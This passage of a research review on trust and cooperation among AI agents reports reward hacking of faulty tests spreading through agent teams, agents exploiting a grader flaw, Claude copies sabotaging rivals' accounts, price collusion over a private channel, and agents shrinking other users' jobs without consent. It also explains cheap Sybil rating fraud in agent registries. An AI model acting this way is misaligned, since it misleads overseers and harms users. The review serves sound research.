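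Suppose Northnet's agent defects in every round against one neighbour that always defects. If Projection is 1.5, each of these defections adds 1.5 imaginary defections to its count for Southnet's agent, while each cooperative move by Southnet's agent adds 1 to the count of cooperative moves. Its estimate of the chance that Southnet's agent will defect drifts towards 60%, although Southnet's agent has never defected. If Northnet's agent then defects against Southnet's agent, Southnet's agent has a real defection to count, and the suspicion can spread further.

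In the simulations, a single constant defector could cause defection across a substantial part of the network when Projection was above 1.5. Babino and colleagues estimate that Projection in people is only about 0.54. But in a version where an agent's own cooperation makes it more trusting, a Projection of 0.75 could be enough for collapse. Without Paranoia, the network stayed highly cooperative. With more Paranoia, it withstood defectors up to a critical share and then collapsed abruptly. At the highest levels of Paranoia, one defector was enough to push the network towards total defection.

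Paranoia did not cause this damage without Projection. The network was fragile because agents generalised from their own defections to everyone else. These are human biases, and the simulations don't show that AI agents share them.

Reputation can create a tipping point even without any bias. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) studies games in which several agents interact at once, and finds that under every stable cooperative rule, agents help only if all the others have good reputations. If 90% of agents are in good standing, there is a 59% chance that everyone in a random group of five is. If only 70% are, the chance falls to 17%. Whether cooperation grows or collapses can therefore depend on the reputations agents start with.

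### Partners, prompts and settings

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) measures how much the outcome depends on the experimenter's choices. Four models each wrote 25 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral). In simulated populations of 12 agents, attitudes that earned more tended to replace the others. Every run ended with all 12 agents sharing one attitude, so the useful figure is how often each attitude took over.

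The models wrote their strategies in response to either a direct request or one disguised as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation. In a third condition, they answered the direct request, then criticized and rewrote their strategies. The table shows the share of 500 runs that ended with only aggressive agents.

| Model and prompt | Equal start | Equal start, 10% of moves reversed | Aggressive majority at the start | Aggressive majority, 10% of moves reversed |
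|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewritten | 23% | 29% | 59% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, disguised | 24% | 40% | 65% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, direct | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, rewritten | 4% | 25% | 28% | 60% |
| Chance alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

The prompt seems to matter at least as much as the provider, although Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the provider is the strongest correlate of the outcome. With an aggressive majority and no reversed moves, asking Claude to rewrite its strategies raised the share of aggressive endings from 12% to 59%. When all four models received the direct request, their shares ranged only from 12% to 36%. The ranking of developers also differs between studies. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model in Zúñiga Bolívar's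 study, whereas its GPT-4o came last in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, though that used a different game.

The 500 runs make these percentages look more certain than they are. All the runs for a given model and prompt drew on the same 75 strategies, so they don't show how much the result would change if the model wrote a new set.

A strategy's label can also be a poor guide to how much it cooperates. With the direct request and an equal start, 49% of Claude's runs ended with only cooperative agents and another 49% with only neutral ones. But Claude's neutral strategies cooperated with each other on every move, so about 98% of runs ended in nearly full cooperation.

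Results in other experiments also depend on the settings. In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) found that changing the mutation rate, replacement rate or memory length could switch evolving strategies from cooperation to defection. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) takes rules for judging conduct from language models' verdicts, which changed with the names and context in the prompt. Its cooperation index is the average cooperation in a simulated population that applies one of these rules, which stays fixed.

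### When random fluctuation helps

Variation between or within runs isn't always a bad sign. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) found that randomness in learning can roughly double the share of pairs that end up cooperating. Their agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and remember the last round. They can settle on constant defection, Grim or win-stay lose-shift, but only win-stay lose-shift keeps cooperation going after an occasional wrong move.

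Barfuss and Meylahn first had agents learn from exact averages, without randomness. At best, 40% to 50% of starting points led to win-stay lose-shift. The share rose to over 80% when agents learned from batches of a few thousand actual rounds, which introduced random errors into their estimates. These errors probably dislodge agents from defection and Grim more easily than from win-stay lose-shift, so pairs gradually settle into cooperation.

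Agents took around 100,000 steps to reach that state when they learned in batches, and about a million when they learned after every move. An owner could not let a network agent make that many mistakes with real customers, so this kind of learning would have to happen in simulation.

Goll and colleagues' agents eventually lost cooperation, while Barfuss and Meylahn's gained it. Memory and payoffs explain the difference. An agent that remembers the last round can punish defection, so cooperation can be an equilibrium. Barfuss and Meylahn also gave a lone defector 1.5 points, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. With these payoffs, if agents rarely explore, win-stay lose-shift is stable as long as they value the next round at more than half of the current one. With the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is never stable, so random fluctuation could not lead the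 agents to a stable cooperative state of this kind.

### Similar averages, different agents

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) compared nine open-weight models with people who had played a prisoner's dilemma in large networks. In each round, an agent chose either to cooperate with all its neighbours or to defect against all of them. It earned 7 points for each neighbour when both cooperated and 10 for each cooperator it defected against. Cooperating with a defector and mutual defection both earned nothing, so the only incentive to defect was the extra 3 points from each cooperator.

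The nine models produced very different levels of cooperation. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose the one closest to the human average, a version of Llama 4, for the detailed comparison. The table shows the mean share of cooperative moves per player, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 37% (17) | 29% (7) |
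| Grid, neighbours reshuffled every round | 29% (21) | 24% (5) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 41% (16) | 31% (15) |
| Uneven network, neighbours reshuffled every round | 32% (21) | 36% (9) |

Llama 4 also reproduced the early fall and later levelling-off of human cooperation. Its averages matched the human ones only roughly, and the differences between individual players matched much less well. In at least two of the four settings, a simulation in which every player cooperated with the same fixed probability came closer to the human spread than Llama 4 did.

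Llama 4 also responded to its neighbours differently from people. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who cooperated, with one line after a cooperative move and another after a defection. Llama 4's responses were often steeper and less regular, and on the fixed grid its response after a defection sloped the opposite way from people's. Replacing 20% of the agents with random players brought some of the group's fluctuations closer to the human pattern but did not correct how the model responded to neighbours.

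A group average can therefore be roughly right for the wrong reasons. It might still predict cooperation in a similar network, but not what would happen if an operator got more of an agent's neighbours to cooperate.

### What a study should report

Studies should report the result of every run, or at least how many runs ended near full cooperation and how many near full defection. The number of runs should depend on how rare a failure the experimenter wants to detect. If cooperation collapses in one run in 20, an experimenter needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. Some of those runs should also use newly written strategies or reworded prompts, because repeating exactly the same set-up misses much of the variation.

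A graph of cooperation over time would show cycles, late collapses and runs that were still changing when the experiment stopped. In Goll and colleagues' experiment, such a graph would not have been enough without a much longer run or different starting estimates. The long phase of apparent cooperation did not occur when they started both estimates very high.

Recovery from an accidental defection needs a separate test, because contrite players, who recover, and tit-for-tat players, who don't, can both score 100% in an error-free game. Experimenters can force one defection and report how many rounds cooperation takes to return to its previous level, and how often it never does. *SODE* (2026) measures the immediate reaction by comparing how often an agent cooperates after mutual cooperation with how often it cooperates after its partner has exploited it. A large drop shows that the agent protects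 itself, but not whether it later forgives.

Agents should also face partners they did not train with, including other models and deliberate exploiters. Vallinder and Hughes tested only groups of identical models, and note that real groups are more likely to be mixed. *SODE* compares how often an agent cooperates with generous partners and with exploitative ones. This comparison distinguishes an agent that cooperates at random half the time from one that cooperates only with generous partners, even though both can score 50% overall.

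### When volatility means low trust

A varying cooperation score is evidence about trust only if the agents' choices depend on what they expect from each other. Even then, it usually indicates trust near the confidence threshold rather than very low trust. In the assurance game with a threshold of 75%, an agent whose trust moves between 73% and 77% switches between constant defection and constant cooperation. An agent with 20% trust always defects, so its score doesn't vary.

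In the cycles that Imhof and colleagues describe, cooperation collapses because too many agents cooperate unconditionally, so making them more trusting would only help the defectors. Goll and colleagues' agents form no explicit expectation about their partner, and their behavior swings because their estimates of their own payoffs are out of date. Agents that have agreed to take turns also change their moves constantly while still cooperating.

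Low trust is a better explanation if cooperation falls after an agent sees or misreads a defection and returns when it gets good evidence about its partner. Experimenters can also ask agents how likely their partner is to cooperate and compare the answers with the threshold. A more direct test is to bind the partner to cooperate and let the agent verify this. If an agent that had been defecting then cooperates, it was defecting because it doubted its partner. If it still defects, more trust would not have led it to cooperate.

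## Evidence from large agent groups and live systems

In three large experiments published in October and November 2026, agents behaved worse in groups than a single agent did, and mistrust explains little of the difference.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed agents not to work around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example with code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

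Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could open a file that showed their teammates' earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

No agent's result depended on a teammate's, so the agents had nothing to fear from each other. They seem to have treated the system's acceptance of code as permission to cheat. When single agents read only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and did not see that sentence. A file containing an accepted cheat also gave agents a method that worked. It mattered less who had cheated, since 84 of 84 agents copied an accepted cheat that the file attributed to a teammate,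 and 72 of 84 copied it when the file presented it as their own earlier attempt.

Agents still copied the cheat after it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. Agents can therefore learn bad conduct from a public record of it. If a registry described exactly how Southnet's agent had doctored its logs, other agents might learn to do the same.

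Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was labeled "accepted".

Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

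Google DeepMind saw a similar spread among 100 agents working on 71 shared problems, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). After about an hour, when the group had correctly solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the group had used the flaw to get credit for the other 34. DeepMind reports that some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure. Competition can lead agents to cheat to protect themselves against others who cheat, much as fear can lead to defection in a social dilemma, but we can't tell from a single case whether this happened or the agents just copied each other.

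### Teams with a shared goal

Agents can also fail each other when they have no conflicting interests. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

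Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 patients, but 28 had sepsis. No program could both treat them all and stay within budget, so the experiment measures which goal the agents sacrificed. Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did, by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7, and only 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents of the five models, at 3 points.

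Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program, tested the whole program less often, and were less likely to fix a harm they had noticed. Across all five models, the share of cases caught was about 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. This gap shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. But the model that labelled these behaviours had access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its labels. The same behaviours explained the gap much less well in the news task.

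Peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the sepsis detection rate 26 percentage points above an ordinary team's. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. Northnet and Southnet could copy this arrangement only if they agreed whose agent should lead.

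### One agent for each user

In *Worse Together*, the users' interests did conflict. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which users shared a scarce resource, and compared one agent serving all the users with a separate agent for each. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other.

| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent for everybody | One agent per user |
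|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Limited time to test and release software | Share of best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar, with medical details spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user made a special request. A single agent fulfilled it about twice as often as separate agents did.

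Many of the failures came from agents not acting or not reading their messages. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but the message had reached its working context in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without it.

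Agents also lacked shared priorities. In the software setting, telling Opus 5 agents the release manager's order of priority brought them to about 97% of the best possible value, even though each still served its own user. In the clinic setting, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised Opus 5's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that a single agent achieved without them. If fear of exploitation had been the main problem, such instructions should have helped much less.

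The GPT and Qwen agents directly harmed other users by stopping or shrinking their jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did this. Yet runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than other runs of the same scenario. A cooperation index based on joint gains would therefore usually rate them as more cooperative, despite the harm to those users.

### When agents suspect sabotage

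Mistrust best explains the agents' defection in an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three copies of a Claude model had four hours to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs.

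The agents' incompatible instructions created the conflict, and mistrust probably made it worse. Many truces followed once agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions, not hostile intentions. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Greater capability did not guarantee restraint, since Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace.

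Anthropic also found agents that trusted too easily. In one test, an agent made decisions based on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. In a pricing game, agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, a form of cooperation that would come at their customers' expense.

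### A market among colleagues

Agents with different owners have also traded real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each gave a Claude agent a $100 budget and a list of things to buy and sell. The agents negotiated for a week without consulting their owners. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners then met to exchange the goods.

The experiment shows that agents can find partners and agree on prices in ordinary language. It is a weak test of trust because the employer of the agents' owners ran the market, and the owners were colleagues, so a seller who failed to hand over a snowboard would have had to face the buyer at work.

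Anthropic ran parallel versions in which some people's agents used a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, without their knowledge. For the same item, the stronger Opus 4.5 earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. But people rated the fairness of deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. If people can't tell when their agent got a poor deal, ratings based on their satisfaction won't show it.

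### Registries and payments between strangers

Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for public registries on blockchains, gives agents that are strangers to each other three substitutes for a shared employer: an identity for each agent, a record of its ratings from clients, and independent checks of its work. A separate system, x402, lets agents pay for data and services in digital dollars. It does not hold the payment back until the buyer receives what it paid for, so it does not protect the buyer against a dishonest seller.

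*The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 386,665 registered identities on 26 blockchains and 11.64 million x402 payments in 30 days. Three other studies looked at the activity behind such totals. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to May 2026. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 280 days of x402 payments. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) covers Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026.

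| Headline number | What lay behind it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 173,473 registered agents | Only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file listing a service | Xiong and colleagues |
| More than 150,000 ratings | Over 98% on each blockchain cited no payment or task | Xiong and colleagues |
| 136.7 million payments on Base | 85% were circular or between linked accounts | Ling and colleagues |
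| 1.5 million agents on Moltbook | About 17,000 human accounts ran them | *The Moltbook Illusion* |

Payment counts are easy to inflate because intermediaries cover the transaction fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in fees, which the intermediaries would pay. Ling and colleagues could trace only $188,000 of the $44.1 million that changed hands to identifiable services, and at most $20.3 million was independent trade. The third ERC-8004 registry, which is for independent checks, was not yet operating on any of the three blockchains when Xiong and colleagues finished collecting data.

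### How to fake a good record

Reputation theory mostly assumes that observers' mistakes are honest. In an open registry, an attacker can supply the observers and choose what false ratings they give. ERC-8004 bars owners from rating their own agents, but it checks only the account's address, so an owner can rate from a new account.

Such false identities are called Sybils. Xiong and colleagues looked for them by tracing which account had first sent money to each reviewer. By this test, 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base belonged to coordinated groups. Removing their ratings would leave 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base with no ratings.

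These shares may be too high. Ling and colleagues point out that a legitimate wallet service may fund many customers' accounts from one source, so shared funding doesn't prove shared control. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which independent customers would be unlikely to do.

Buying a better score takes very little money. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and no rating can exceed 100. To raise its average to a target *t*, an attacker needs

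*n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more to reach 90. At the median fee on Base, $0.0027 per rating, that comes to about one cent. The median agent needed only one extra rating to reach 90.

ERC-8004 doesn't cap ratings at 100, which makes sabotage just as easy. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

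A more careful rating formula helps only while most raters are honest. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a rating service that limits the effect of any one rating. In simulations, Cairn rarely misjudged honest agents while slanderers were a minority, but it misjudged nearly all honest agents as slanderers approached half of all raters. Where accounts are almost free, an attacker can create enough of them to outnumber the honest raters.

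An agent with a bad reputation can escape it by starting again with a new account. In Cairn it may only need to wait, because the weight of old ratings halves every three days. By Cairn's formula, ten of the worst possible ratings lower a new agent's score from 0.50 to 0.18, but after nine days without further ratings the score rises to 0.44. Making ratings fade more slowly would prevent this, but it would also make it harder for an agent that had improved to recover its reputation.

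Owners can also sell an account with a good record, since ERC-8004 identities are transferable. The proposal *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would tie each identity permanently to one account. It would also halve an agent's quality score if the agent has only one rating, and give the score full weight only after 1,024 ratings. However, 1,024 fake ratings would cost less than $3 at Base's fees.

An attacker who can impersonate an agent's owner doesn't need a fake account to spread a false accusation. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents in a live laboratory, a researcher posing as an agent's owner told it that a named person was planning violence. She instructed it to warn all its email contacts and to ask other agents to post about the alleged threat. The accusation damaged the person's reputation among the agents.

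### Making fraud expensive

Xiong and colleagues recommend that registries use medians instead of averages, cap each reviewer's influence and require evidence of a real transaction. Proof of payment alone would not be enough, because an owner could pay its own agent through a second account, get the money back and still have the receipt. At least some of the x402 traffic that Ling and colleagues traced already consists of such circular payments.

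*AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting how much money a trust network can authorise. If honest agents are willing to risk a total of $50 on a group of accounts, the group's limit stays at $50 even if its owner adds a thousand false identities that vouch for each other. This protects honest agents only if they don't extend too much credit to the group.

A good reputation, even a genuine one, makes a final fraud more profitable because it brings in more business. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models this problem for agents without persistent identities and identifies conditions under which reputation alone can't prevent fraud. In those cases, a financial penalty can change the agent's incentives. If Southnet's agent had to leave a deposit before receiving Northnet's logs, it could still abandon its account but would lose the deposit.

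### Observing agents outside the laboratory

Live systems show how people use and abuse a scheme when real money is involved. Measurements showed that some registries contained little besides false ratings. Game theory could predict that cheap accounts would produce false ratings, but not the extent of the problem.

Observation is much weaker evidence about causes than experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that used a message board to share ways to cheat. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have attracted agents inclined to cheat as well as led others to do so. Vaid could separate these explanations by choosing which agents saw a cheat.

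None of these field studies measures what agents believe about each other. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) comes closest to claiming that it does. It interprets "karma", the platform's reputation score, as a sign of trust between agents, and found a moderate correlation (0.43) between agents' karma and their follower counts. But both numbers could reflect popularity. When Chard and colleagues sampled 5,000 Moltbook agents, karma had almost no correlation (0.02) with the judged quality of their comments. People can also post through agents' accounts (*When Agents Talk*, 2026), so some of the apparent trust may not come from agents.

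Registry ratings are no better a measure of belief, because reviewers choose what to publish and often have never dealt with the agent. Like experimenters, a marketplace could ask agents before each deal how much they trust their partner, then compare the answers with how often partners deliver.
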